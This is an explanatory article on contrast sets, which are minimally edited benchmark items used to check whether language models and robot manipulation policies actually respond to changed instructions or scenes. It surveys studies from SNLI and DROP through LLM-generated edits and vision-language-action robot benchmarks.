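# Contrast sets for testing whether language models and robots follow changed instructions

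## What a contrast set is and why ordinary test sets can mislead

A contrast set is a small group of test cases for a machine learning model. An evaluator makes one by slightly editing a single case from an existing benchmark, usually so that the correct answer changes. If the model's answer changes to match, it is probably responding to what the evaluator changed. If the model repeats its old answer, it got the original case right for some other reason. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues introduced the method under this name for language tasks in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), and roboticists have since used it to test robots that follow instructions in words.

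The simplest example comes from Language-Table, a simulator in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table. In *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) took a test instruction to move a block to the right and changed "right" to "left", but the arm still pushed the block to the right. The original test could not have revealed this problem, because a push to the right would have passed whether or not the arm was following the instruction. The policy controlling the arm had probably learned in training to push right in scenes like this one, though Anwar and colleagues say only that it "may be overfit to direction in some cases".

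### How a test set inherits the gaps in its training data

Most benchmarks come from a single round of data collection. Their makers gather many examples, shuffle them, and set some aside as the test set. Each test item is therefore an independent draw from the same distribution as the training items ("i.i.d.", or independent and identically distributed). Testing on these items exposes a model that has only memorised its training items, but not one that relies on a pattern running through the whole collection, because the test items share that pattern.

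The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) is the classic example of a test set that can mislead. Each item pairs a premise sentence with a hypothesis sentence, and the model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To produce the items, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind per caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified shortcuts the workers used. "Sleeping" contradicts nearly any activity, so it is a quick way to write a contradiction. Many of the photos showed dogs, which is probably why workers wrote about cats when they needed a contradiction. As a result, according to Gardner and colleagues, "sleeping" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples in either the training set or the test set. A caption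 about a sleeping cat does entail that a cat is sleeping, but SNLI has hardly any such items. A model can therefore learn to answer "contradiction" whenever either word appears, and those answers will almost never be marked wrong on the test set.

To measure how well such tricks work, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It never saw a premise, so it could not judge whether one sentence followed from the other, but it labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly. Always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. They then split the test set into items this classifier got right (easy) and items it got wrong (hard). The best of three models they retrained on both premises and hypotheses scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

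Gururangan and colleagues explain why removing the easy items may not fix the problem. For example, removing the contradictions that contain the word "no" leaves "no" mostly in the other two classes, which creates a new imbalance.

Newer benchmarks have the same problem. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model to answer multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options, compared with 10% for guessing. A language model had written many of MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options. The model that couldn't see the questions even scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset of the older HellaSwag benchmark selected to reduce this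 problem, compared with 87% on HellaSwag itself.

These numbers show that a shortcut exists in the data but, as Chandak and colleagues note, not that a particular model uses it when it can read the question. To test that, an evaluator needs cases in which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer, and the benchmark lacks them.

### The geometric picture and the definition

Gardner and colleagues explain their remedy with a drawing. Each possible input is a point on a plane, coloured by its correct answer, with a winding border between the colours. If the benchmark's makers sampled points from the whole plane, only a rule with an equally winding border could sort them. But if some regions are missing, as they were when the crowd workers left out entailed sentences about sleeping cats, a much simpler line may separate the remaining points. The test points lie in the same remaining regions, so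 the simple line scores well on them too.

Next, we draw a small circle around one test point. Part of the circle reaches into a blank region across the true border, where the simple line gives the wrong answer. Nobody can fill all the blank regions of a language, but it is feasible to fill a small circle around each of a few hundred test points.

The definition follows the drawing. Let x be an original case with correct answer y, and let d measure the distance between two inputs. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all pairs (x′, y′) for which

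d(x, x′) < ε,

where y′ is the correct answer to x′ and ε is the radius of the circle. A contrast set C(x) is any sample of points from this set, usually chosen so that y′ ≠ y. "Boundary" is a slightly odd word here, since it refers to labelled points and not to a line. Gardner and colleagues chose this version because sentences, unlike points on a plane, do not form a continuous space through which one could draw a line.

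An invented SNLI item shows why the edits should be small. The premise describes two dogs running through a field, the hypothesis is "The dogs are sleeping", and the correct answer is contradiction. If the premise is changed so that the dogs are dozing in the field, the correct answer becomes entailment. The hypothesis stays the same, so a model that relies on the word "sleeping" will repeat its old answer and be wrong. A complete rewrite might have removed that word as well, and then a wrong answer would not show whether the model had relied on it.

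In practice, no formula gives d. The number of changed words is a poor measure, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a long rewording may change nothing that matters. Gardner and colleagues instead have experts, preferably the people who made the dataset, judge the distance and choose which nearby points to sample. One of their examples comes from NLVR2, a benchmark of statements about pairs of photos. The original statement describes two chow dogs, similar in colour and pose, face to face in one of the images. One edit changes "two" to "three", another changes the dogs to cats, and a third keeps the statement but replaces a photo. The new photo may differ greatly from the old one pixel by pixel, but a person can see that it is nearly the same case with a different answer.

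All of these are answer-changing edits. An edit after which the correct answer stays the same, such as a rewording, is an answer-preserving edit.

The measure used with contrast sets is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every case right, including the original. It is much stricter than accuracy. Suppose each set holds one yes-or-no question and one edited version with the opposite answer. A model whose output does not depend on the edited words gives the same answer to both, so it gets exactly one right in every set. Its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. Gardner and colleagues tried the method on ten datasets, and the model they tested scored lower on the edited cases than on the original test set for every dataset.

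The idea behind contrast sets predates the name. Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words that differ in a single sound and in meaning, to show that a language treats the two sounds as distinct. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a similar test for machines, using pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small, and "it" refers to the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that a clue that does not depend on the swapped word must favor the same answer in both sentences, so it fails on one of them.

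### Adversarial examples, paraphrase tests and fresh test sets

Contrast sets differ from adversarial examples, though the two are easy to confuse. An adversarial example changes the model's answer even though the correct answer is the same. In image recognition, for instance, an attacker adds noise too faint for people to notice, and the classifier changes its label. When an edit in a contrast set changes the correct answer, a model fails by keeping its original answer. Attackers also tend to search for whatever fools one particular model. Gardner and colleagues want people writing contrast sets to work without looking at a model's outputs, because otherwise the set would reflect that model's quirks.

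Jia and Liang (2017) give the two faults names in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. A model is oversensitive if it treats two inputs with the same meaning as different. It is overstable if it treats inputs with different meanings as the same, for example a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. The methods do not divide as neatly as the faults, though. Jia and Liang's test adds a distracting sentence to a paragraph without changing the correct answer. This makes it adversarial by Gardner and colleagues' criterion, but the fault it exposes is overstability. The average score of sixteen reading systems fell from 75% to 36% on this test.

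A paraphrase test uses only edits that preserve the answer, so it measures oversensitivity. Used alone, it can be badly misleading. The SNLI classifier that was given no premises would pass any test that reworded them, because its answers could not depend on them.

Another option is to collect a new test set in the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for two well-known image benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Accuracy dropped, which they attributed to slightly harder images, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A new test set is a good way to check whether years of reuse have spoiled the old one. But Gardner and colleagues note that it can't be expected to close the gaps, because the same collection process brings back similar biases, and new crowd workers given dog photos, for example, would presumably write about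 cats again.

### Robots that take instructions

A robot policy is the learned program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers make by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it further on robot data. They hope that what the model learned about objects and words in pretraining will help it control the robot. OpenVLA is a typical example. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a language model with seven billion parameters that outputs actions as tokens from its vocabulary.

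A robot gives no answer to mark right or wrong, so the definition of a contrast set has to be adapted for robots. Anwar and colleagues describe a test case by its instruction, its starting scene and the behaviour they expect. An edit can alter the instruction or the scene, and either way the expected behaviour may change or stay the same. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, offer a criterion for telling which has happened, namely whether an expert would now have to act differently. Shortening "pick up the carrot" to "pick up carrot" doesn't change what an expert has to do. Asking for the knife beside the carrot does, and so does moving the carrot to another part of the table, even though the instruction stays the same.

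Robot benchmarks can have gaps at least as wide as SNLI's. Li and colleagues found that on LIBERO, the standard simulated benchmark for VLAs, developers fine-tune each released policy on ten instructions and then test it on the same ten, character for character. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test task also has the same objects, surroundings and goal as its training task, with only minor shifts in where the objects start. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, trace the problem to how people collect robot data. A kitchen scene allows many tasks, but the demonstrations cover only a few of them, so a policy can identify the task from the scene alone.

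The robotic counterpart of the premise-blind classifier is a policy that gets no instruction. *LangForce* (2026) trained one on images alone, and it succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 household tasks, against 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. Fang and colleagues took trained policies and removed the instruction at test time. OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger descendant of OpenVLA, still succeeded 98.2% of the time on LIBERO's Object suite, so a high score there doesn't require using the instruction. On the Goal suite, where the scene is fixed and mainly the words distinguish the tasks, it succeeded only 10.0% of the time. That difference is good evidence for their explanation.

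Paraphrase tests have also misled people here. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded the instructions and found OpenVLA-OFT fairly robust, with success falling from 97.1% to 81.5%. When they changed the requested object from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success dropped to nearly zero. They concluded that such policies tend to ignore language altogether, which is probably too sweeping. Li and colleagues found that base OpenVLA needs the instruction for nearly all of its success, and that a single rewording lowered its success by 38 percentage points on one suite. Across the policies they tested, rewording reduced success only where success depended heavily on the instruction. A small loss under rewording can therefore mean either that a policy copes well with language or that it doesn't use it, and an edit that changes the correct answer distinguishes the two.

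Every edited case needs its own correct behaviour to score against, because a model can change its behaviour and still not follow the new instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, asked six VLAs for a different object in a familiar scene. Three went to the location of the scene's old task, as if the instruction had not changed. The other three, all from the π family, went somewhere new, but mostly to where the requested object had stood during training, and it was no longer there. If an object stays in its training position, an ordinary test cannot distinguish a model that finds it by sight from one that returns to a learned location, because the arm goes to the same place either way.

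### Two meanings of "beyond the benchmark"

Contrast sets test a model on cases that the benchmark leaves out but that are close to its own items. They are not meant to test new kinds of situation, such as unfamiliar objects, another robot arm or a different sort of task. Gardner and colleagues ask authors to stick to the phenomena already present in the original test set, and Anwar and colleagues state that they do not try to estimate performance outside the domain the test set represents.

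In Gao and colleagues' running example, asking for a knife that already lies next to the carrot is a nearby case, while replacing the carrot with a zucchini introduces a new object. Fang and colleagues' benchmark has a separate suite for objects absent from the policies' fine-tuning data. If a policy cannot fetch the knife from a scene it knows, its benchmark score was misleading about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. If it cannot handle a zucchini, that limit is worth knowing, but it is outside what the original score covered.

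The boundary between a nearby case and a new one is a judgement, as is the distance d. Zhou and colleagues moved objects away from their usual positions in LIBERO. Success fell to zero for OpenVLA and the VLA π0 soon after the shift passed 0.2 simulator units, while the newer π0.5 kept succeeding up to roughly 0.4. The evaluator has to decide, preferably before seeing the scores, whether a bottle that far from its usual place is still the same task or a new one.

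## Writing contrast sets for language models

Writers of contrast sets have to judge how far each edit moves an example from the original, and seeing a model's answers can easily sway those judgements. It helps to work in a fixed order and settle the edits and their correct answers before anyone runs a model. The steps below follow Gardner and colleagues, except that the check in step 5 is stricter than most of theirs.

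1. List the abilities that the benchmark should test. For a parser, a program that works out how the words of a sentence fit together, one entry might be deciding what a phrase such as "with forks" describes. Another might be deciding how much of the sentence an "and" joins.
2. Draw original cases from the benchmark's test set. Some abilities will not fit some cases, so keep a record of the cases skipped.
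3. Make one small edit for each ability and leave the rest alone, so that any wording a model might use as a shortcut is still there.
4. Write down the correct answer to the edited case before running a model on it.
5. Have a second person answer the edited case without seeing either the new answer or the original one. If the two people disagree, repair the edit or drop it.
6. Tag the edit with its type, such as "number changed" or "order of events changed", so that the results can show which abilities a model lacks.

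### Edits for three benchmarks

DROP is a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, mostly on American football games, censuses and wars. The questions are meant to require counting, sorting or arithmetic, but the crowd workers who wrote them left patterns that could help a model guess the answers. The most common answer to "How many...?" was 2, and questions about the order of events usually followed the order of the paragraph.

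Gardner and colleagues made three kinds of edit to DROP. One adds a step of reasoning. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reproduces an example about auctions of paintings by Jean-Michel Basquiat. The original question asks how much more the painting sold in 2007 fetched than the one sold in 2008, and the answer is $1,077,500. The edited question asks how much more a painting sold in 2016 fetched than those two combined, and the answer becomes $29,177,500. Another kind of edit reverses part of the question, such as by changing "shortest" to "longest".

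The third kind of edit changes the order of events. In one paragraph, the Spanish regain Bahia and Breda in the spring of 1625 and repulse the English at Cadiz in the autumn. The edit changes the date of Cadiz to the previous winter but leaves it second in the paragraph. A model that picks the first event mentioned as the earliest will now be wrong.

The tags from step 6 were useful here. On a sample of 100 edited questions, the DROP model that Gardner and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 67.5 on questions with an added step, 53.2 on those with a reversed meaning and 47.3 on those with reordered events. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The low score on reordered events is consistent with the model relying on the shortcut in the data, though only about 25 of the questions were of that type.

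For NLVR2, a benchmark of statements about pairs of photos, most text edits changed a quantity, an object or a property. "At least one dog" became "exactly one dog", and "twice the number of dogs" became "three times the number of dogs". Other edits replaced a photo. Suppose the left photo shows two dogs, the right photo shows one, and the statement is that there are more dogs on the left. Replacing the right photo with one that shows two dogs makes the statement false. A text edit took about thirty seconds and a photo edit about two minutes.

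Parsing examples took much longer to edit. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" describes the eating, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. To edit such a sentence, the annotator kept the preposition and replaced the noun phrase next to it. For example, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency", so the "with" phrase now describes the demanding instead of the talks. Only a small fraction of sentences allow such a change. The annotator also had to find a replacement that sounded natural and redo part of the grammatical annotation. Each edit took 10 to 15 minutes, and the finished set has only 150 edits.

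The sentences that allow this edit were also harder than average even before editing. The parser attached 64.7% of the chosen prepositions correctly in the original sentences, compared with 79.0% of all prepositions in the same data. An evaluator who can edit only some of the cases should therefore compare the score on the edited cases with the score on their originals rather than on the full test set, which may be easier.

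### The results of 2020

The table gives the results for all ten datasets. Each model was at or near the best of its time, and Gardner and colleagues trained it on the benchmark's own training set. The scores are percentages, but the measure differs between datasets, so scores can't be compared across rows. Where Gardner and colleagues give only total hours, the last column divides those hours by the number of edited cases.

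| Benchmark | Task | Original test | Edited cases | Consistency | Minutes per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a statement about two photos true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | 0.5 (text), 2 (photo) |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 7 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 4 |
| English parsing | What does a prepositional phrase describe? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 10–15 |
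| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 3 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic over a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1 |
| Quoref | Questions that turn on whom a pronoun means | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 3 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 4 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 3 |
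| MC-TACO | How long, how often or when things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 1 |

Gardner and colleagues estimate that each example takes 1 to 3 minutes to write for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand. IMDb reviews took longer because they are long and an edit has to reverse the opinion throughout. Three people spent about 70 hours on 588 of them.

Parsing is the most informative result, with one of the lowest consistency scores, 17.3%. The parser rarely got both versions of a sentence right, even though there were usually only two plausible things for the phrase to describe. It seems to have learned whether "demanded" or "talks" goes better with "with", and to have made little use of the words that came next. A parser of the same design scores 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, the standard test of English parsing. Any particular sequence like "demanded talks with" is rare, so an ordinary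 test set might never have exposed the fault. The IMDb model, by contrast, got both versions of a review right 77.8% of the time, so it was mostly responding to the opinion expressed.

These drops may have occurred because the edits made the questions harder or more confusing. To check, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 original cases and their edited versions for each of four datasets, and nobody answered questions they had written. They scored 94.3 on the originals and 93.9 on the edits for IMDb, 91.5 and 90.3 for PERSPECTRUM, and 76.0 and 73.0 for ROPES. For these three datasets, extra difficulty can explain only a small part of the models' drops.

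The Quoref result is less clear. People's scores fell 6.8 points, from 95.2 to 88.4, while the model's fell 15.1, so harder or faulty questions may account for a good part of the model's drop. The check also leaves out DROP, MC-TACO and parsing, which had the three largest declines. Anyone building a new set should run this check on the types of edit where the model does worst.

### Who writes the edits, and when

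Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets. The creators know which abilities they meant to test and can tell a nearby case from one that raises a new difficulty. Both are hard to explain to crowd workers. The extra work is also small compared with making the dataset.

For CondaQA, a benchmark about negation, crowd workers edited Wikipedia passages in prescribed ways. Gill and colleagues showed a small sample of these edits to 16 language-processing researchers, who accepted 90.3% of the edits meant to undo a negation but only 61.3% of those meant to change what was negated. Gill and colleagues still consider the edits valid and think the workers read the definitions more loosely than the researchers did. Loose readings matter for a contrast set, though, because the tag on an edit may then name the wrong ability.

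Gardner and colleagues allow one exception to the rule against looking at a model's answers, which is to try a handful of edits and learn which abilities are worth the time. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) goes further and suggests using machine-written contrast sets to find where a model fails, then having people write more cases there. This is a sensible way to repair one model but a poor way to compare several, because the model whose failures guided the writing will look worse than it should.

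Gardner and colleagues want contrast sets to be released with the benchmark. By the time someone adds them later, researchers have already designed models and drawn conclusions from the old scores, and the people writing the contrast sets know what current models get wrong. Releasing them at the start also lets the benchmark's creators state in advance what score would satisfy them. Gardner and colleagues accept that late contrast sets are better than none, and they added all ten of their own to existing benchmarks. An evaluator who does the same can limit the influence of known model errors by finishing the list of abilities before looking at any model's mistakes.

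### From grammar rules to language models

In 2020 Gardner and colleagues thought programs could handle rewordings and simple word replacements, but people should write the edits that change the answer. A program that makes such an edit must also supply the correct new answer, which usually takes a model that can already do the task.

Sometimes a rule can supply the new answer. Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, built a system that does this for the premise-and-hypothesis pairs of SNLI and a similar benchmark. The system uses a hand-built grammar of English to convert each sentence into a representation of its meaning, changes one feature, such as the tense, and generates new sentences from the result. GPT-2, an early language model, then picks the most natural one. In one of their examples, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing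 piano". If the premise becomes "Alice may be driving a car", the answer changes from "contradiction" to "neutral".

The grammar could transform only about a fifth of the sentence pairs, and the rules for the new answers were not always right. Moving two statements to different times usually makes them independent, but "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating". Three experts who labelled 100 of the transformed pairs agreed with the rule for 92% of the answer-preserving edits and 76% of the answer-changing ones.

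Even so, the errors are too few to explain the results. The score of RoBERTa, a language model that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task, fell from 90.9% to 15.1% when they added "may" to the premise. When they added transformed pairs to its training data, its score on the "may" edits rose to 99.1%. That is higher than the experts' agreement with the rules, so the model had probably learned the rule along with its mistakes. An edit that always has the same effect on the answer gives models a new shortcut, so a set made this way stops being a good test once models have trained on similar data.

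The next generators were language models. *AutoCAD* (2022) describes Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of original and edited sentences. A user could ask Polyjuice for a negation, an insertion or a deletion, but not for a particular new answer, so people still had to label its output.

An evaluator can prompt a current model to rewrite an example so that it has a specified new answer. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite SNLI hypotheses to change their labels, for example from entailment to contradiction. The model produced 3,000 edits in 90 minutes, while a person taking three minutes per edit would have written 30. Lin checked a tenth of the edits by hand but reports no error rate, so these figures show only how fast the method is.

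### FLUKE

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) also used a model to write the cases, but checked them much more carefully. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o edit test cases from six benchmarks in up to 17 ways, from misspelling a word to swapping who did what to whom, and kept about 100 edited cases for each type of edit and benchmark.

They gave GPT-4o one prompt template per type of edit, with examples. Without further instructions, a model tends to repeat the same edit, so they divided each type into subtypes and spread the cases among them. For example, GPT-4o might have to negate "They were afraid of the robots" using "not", "seldom" or "fearless". A program then discarded edits that changed more than expected, as measured by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one version into the other.

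For the four benchmarks that ask for a label, crowd workers then checked the edits in two stages. In the first, they saw the edit instruction and both versions, and judged whether the edit followed the instruction and read fluently. In the second, workers chose the correct label for the edited case without knowing the original label. They could also answer "neutral" or "not sure", and Otmakhova and colleagues dropped the cases that received those answers. The checking cost €7,233, or just over €1 per finished case.

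In the first stage, GPT-4o's reliability varied widely with the type of edit. Workers accepted 93% of the rewrites into casual English and 73% of the negations, but only 59% of the edits that swapped two people's roles. Acceptance was lowest, at 50%, for edits that replaced a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix. The workers' judgments may partly explain this low rate, since they also agreed with each other least on that type.

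In the second stage, negation changed the correct answer in only 53% of the film reviews and 49% of the sentences where the model had to say whom a pronoun meant. Swapping roles changed it in 82% of the pronoun sentences but only 33% of the dialogues where the model had to spot a contradiction. The type of edit therefore does not determine whether the answer changes, so someone has to work out the correct answer for each case.

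For the other two benchmarks, Otmakhova and colleagues kept only the more reliable types of edit and checked the results themselves. One of these benchmarks is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one problem, a class has 12 girls and 12 boys, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a sports team, and the question is how many pupils are not. The answer is 17. GPT-4o inserted a "not", so that a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys were not on the team. This is a good answer-changing edit, and the new answer is 7. In another problem, about counting blue birds, GPT-4o replaced one "blue" with the made-up word "sprat". The researchers rejected this edit because nobody can tell whether a sprat bird is blue.

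The last benchmark, IFEval, consists of writing instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. One original instruction asked for fewer than ten words in capital letters, and the edit asked for more than ten. The researchers kept this edit and changed the check to match. Another original banned capital letters, and the edit banned punctuation as well. The researchers rejected this edit because writing without any punctuation is much harder, so a failure might be weak evidence that the model had missed the change.

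In tests of five language models on the finished cases, negation caused the most trouble on both benchmarks. It changed whether a model was right in 12.8% of the maths problems and 23.2% of the IFEval cases, compared with 2.9% and 10.5% for all edits together. These counts include cases that went from wrong to right. Two of the models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, ran at a setting that makes their output vary from run to run, so they would have changed some answers without any edit. The gap between negation and the other edits is too large for this variation to explain fully.

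### How often generated edits are wrong

Gill and colleagues measured how much a careful prompt helps. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to write the kinds of edits used in CondaQA and DROP, and one of the researchers judged the results. When they gave the model the instructions written for crowd workers, none of its first 16 attempts to change what a passage negates was valid. They got much better results by splitting the task into steps. The model first identified what the passage negated, then wrote a question with that as its answer, and then edited the sentence so that the answer changed. It produced several candidates, and the researchers used further calls to the model to filter out the bad ones.

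After up to ten rounds of such changes, 98.2% of the edits that undid a negation were valid, as were 96.5% of the rewordings. The valid share was 88.6% for changing what was negated, 86% for changing the order of events and only 65% for adding a step of reasoning. If an evaluator skipped the human check on the added reasoning steps, about a third of those edits in the test would not make the change they were labeled with.

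Machine-written edits can be valid and still make a weaker test than human-written ones. Gill and colleagues kept only valid, unambiguous items and ran five models on both the machine-written and the human-written sets. The machine-written sets were usually easier. On the DROP questions with an added step, for example, GPT-4o's consistency was 34% on the human-written set and 60% on the machine-written set. The questions in the machine-written set were also generated, so the edits may not be the only reason for the gap.

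The ranking of the models also changed on CondaQA, where Llama 3.3 had the highest consistency on the human version and the lowest on the generated one. This result is fragile because there were only about 44 complete sets in each version, and Llama's drop nearly disappeared when each question went into a separate chat. The difference in difficulty is better supported, so a high score on a generated set is less trustworthy than a low one.

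Having a second model do the checking would save a lot of labour. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this on edits that five open models made using two published prompting methods, and had 90 people label a sample. According to these labels, every sampled SNLI edit changed the answer, but only 42% to 73% of the edits meant to reverse a film review did so, depending on the model and method.

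Wang and colleagues then had 15 models estimate the same shares. The best judges had not been fine-tuned on the benchmark and came from a different family than the model that wrote the edits, but even the best estimates were off by 22.78 percentage points on average. A judge can also get the overall share right while misjudging individual edits, so the disagreement on individual edits may be larger. Newer models would probably write and judge better, but an evaluator should measure that on a sample before relying on it.

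Newer models still tend to change too much, at least in code. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), models had to repair programs using small edits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.30 on a measure of unnecessary changes, and 0.16 when the prompt explicitly asked for a minimal edit. The same request lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.07 to 0.06. It is therefore worth asking for minimal edits, but the size of the edits still needs to be measured.

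Recent pipelines add several checks that are easy to run. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that changes a feature a model might use as a shortcut, such as the gender of the person in a text. If a rewrite fails, Claude Opus tries once to correct it. Simple programs also check, among other things, that the text has changed, the words for gender match the intended edit, and the length is 0.75 to 1.30 times the original.

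*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports that two language models independently screened answer-preserving edits to French test questions. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raised one flag, which the researchers judged to be a false alarm. The edits may have been clean, but the screen could also have missed real faults, because its rules passed any edit without clear evidence of one. Adding a few deliberately faulty edits would show whether the screen catches them.

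*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) covers both kinds of edit, for systems that answer questions and cite their evidence. It has six types with 300 pairs each, and the researchers fixed the correct response to every edited case before comparing any outputs. After a rewording or an irrelevant insertion, the system has to give the same supported answer. After a changed value, both the answer and the cited passage have to reflect the change. If the edit deletes a piece of evidence, the correct response is defined as a rule, which the system can satisfy either by finding another route to the answer or by responding that the evidence is insufficient.

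### A worked example

Instructions to a language model usually need a rule of this kind too. For example, thousands of different responses would correctly follow the instruction "List three causes of the First World War in under 50 words." The evaluator therefore writes down what all correct responses must have in common, and does the same for each edited instruction.

| Instruction | What a correct response must contain | Type of edit |
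|---|---|---|
| List three causes of the First World War in under 50 words. | Exactly three causes, at most 49 words | Original case |
| List four causes of the First World War in under 50 words. | Exactly four causes, at most 49 words | Answer-changing |
| List three causes of the First World War in over 50 words. | Exactly three causes, at least 51 words | Answer-changing |
| Name three causes of the First World War, using fewer than 50 words. | Exactly three causes, at most 49 words | Answer-preserving |
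| List three causes of the First World War in under 60 words. | Exactly three causes, at most 59 words | Faulty |

Suppose a model answers the original with three causes in 40 words and gives the same response to every other version. It fails both answer-changing edits, because the response has one cause too few for the first and is too short for the second. It passes the answer-preserving edit.

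It also passes the last version, which makes that edit faulty. Every correct response to the original instruction is still correct under the new one, so a model that still follows the original gets full marks. The edit isn't answer-preserving either, because a 55-word response satisfies the new instruction but not the old one.

An evaluator can catch this fault with a program before testing any model. The program checks a few correct responses to the original against the rule for each edit. All of them should fail the rule for an answer-changing edit and pass the rule for an answer-preserving one.

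This check does not catch edits that make the task much harder. Every old response would fail "in under five words", but hardly anyone could name three causes in four words, so a failure would not show that the model had ignored the new limit. The second person in step 5 should notice this when they try to write a response. They are also needed for edits such as changing "causes" to "consequences", which a program can't check by counting. IFEval++, which extends IFEval with close variants of its instructions, mostly avoids edits of this kind because a program can check its rules.

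## Building contrast sets for robots by editing the instruction or the scene

Anwar and colleagues sort edits to a robot's test case into four kinds, based on whether they change the instruction or the scene and whether they change the correct behaviour. They write Δ for an edit, L for language, S for scene and B for behaviour, so ΔLB is an edit to the instruction that also changes the correct behaviour.

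### The four edits on one table

Suppose a red cup is on the left of a table, a blue cup on the right, and a plate between them. A sponge lies at the back, out of the arm's way. The instruction is "Put the red cup on the plate", and the policy does this correctly.

| Edit | Edited case | Correct behaviour | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔL | The instruction becomes "Set the red cup down on the plate" | Same as before | The policy depends on the exact wording |
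| ΔLB | The instruction becomes "Put the blue cup on the plate" | Pick up the blue cup instead | If the arm takes the red cup, the policy is acting on the scene and not the instruction |
| ΔS | The sponge moves along the back edge | Same as before | Irrelevant parts of the picture affect the policy |
| ΔSB | The two cups swap places | Pick up the red cup, now on the right | If the arm reaches left, the policy has learned a location and does not find the cup by sight |

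A policy that always reaches to the left and one that always looks for the red cup both ignore the instruction. Both pass the original case, ΔL and ΔS, but fail ΔLB. They differ only on ΔSB, because after the swap the first picks up the blue cup and the second still finds the red one.

Making both answer-changing edits at once can hide a fault. If the cups swap places and the instruction asks for the blue one, the policy that always reaches left takes the correct cup. This may have happened in *RoboFollow*, a simulated benchmark (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026). On its spatial tasks, a VLA called Lingbot-VLA scored 0% for choosing the correct target when only the layout changed, but 46% when the instruction changed as well. Running each edit separately before combining them is safer.

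A scene edit can also help explain a failure on an instruction edit. Fang and colleagues asked VLAs for objects that had only been part of the background in training, then removed the object that the old task used. Removing it didn't change the correct behaviour, so this is a ΔS edit. Average success rose from 20% to 40%, which suggests that the old object had been causing many of the failures.

Anwar and colleagues used all four kinds of edit for a wheeled robot in a mock studio flat. Five volunteers arranged the furniture, walked the route they wanted the robot to take and spoke the instruction as they went. Each instruction named two places to visit in turn. The ΔLB edit changed only the second place, so the first half of the correct route stayed the same. The ΔSB edit either moved the destination or put an object in the robot's path. A robot that bumps into an obstacle may still have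 understood the instruction, so these two versions should have separate tags.

For the simulated arm that pushes blocks, they used only the answer-changing edits. Besides reversing the direction, they swapped the two blocks named in the instruction, so the arm had to push the second block to the first. They edited the scene by moving one of the two blocks. They left out the answer-preserving edits, ΔL and ΔS, because they did not reset the table between trials. Once the arm has pushed a block to its goal, the task in a reworded instruction is already done, and the policy can pass without moving. An evaluator who wants to include these edits has to restore the scene first.

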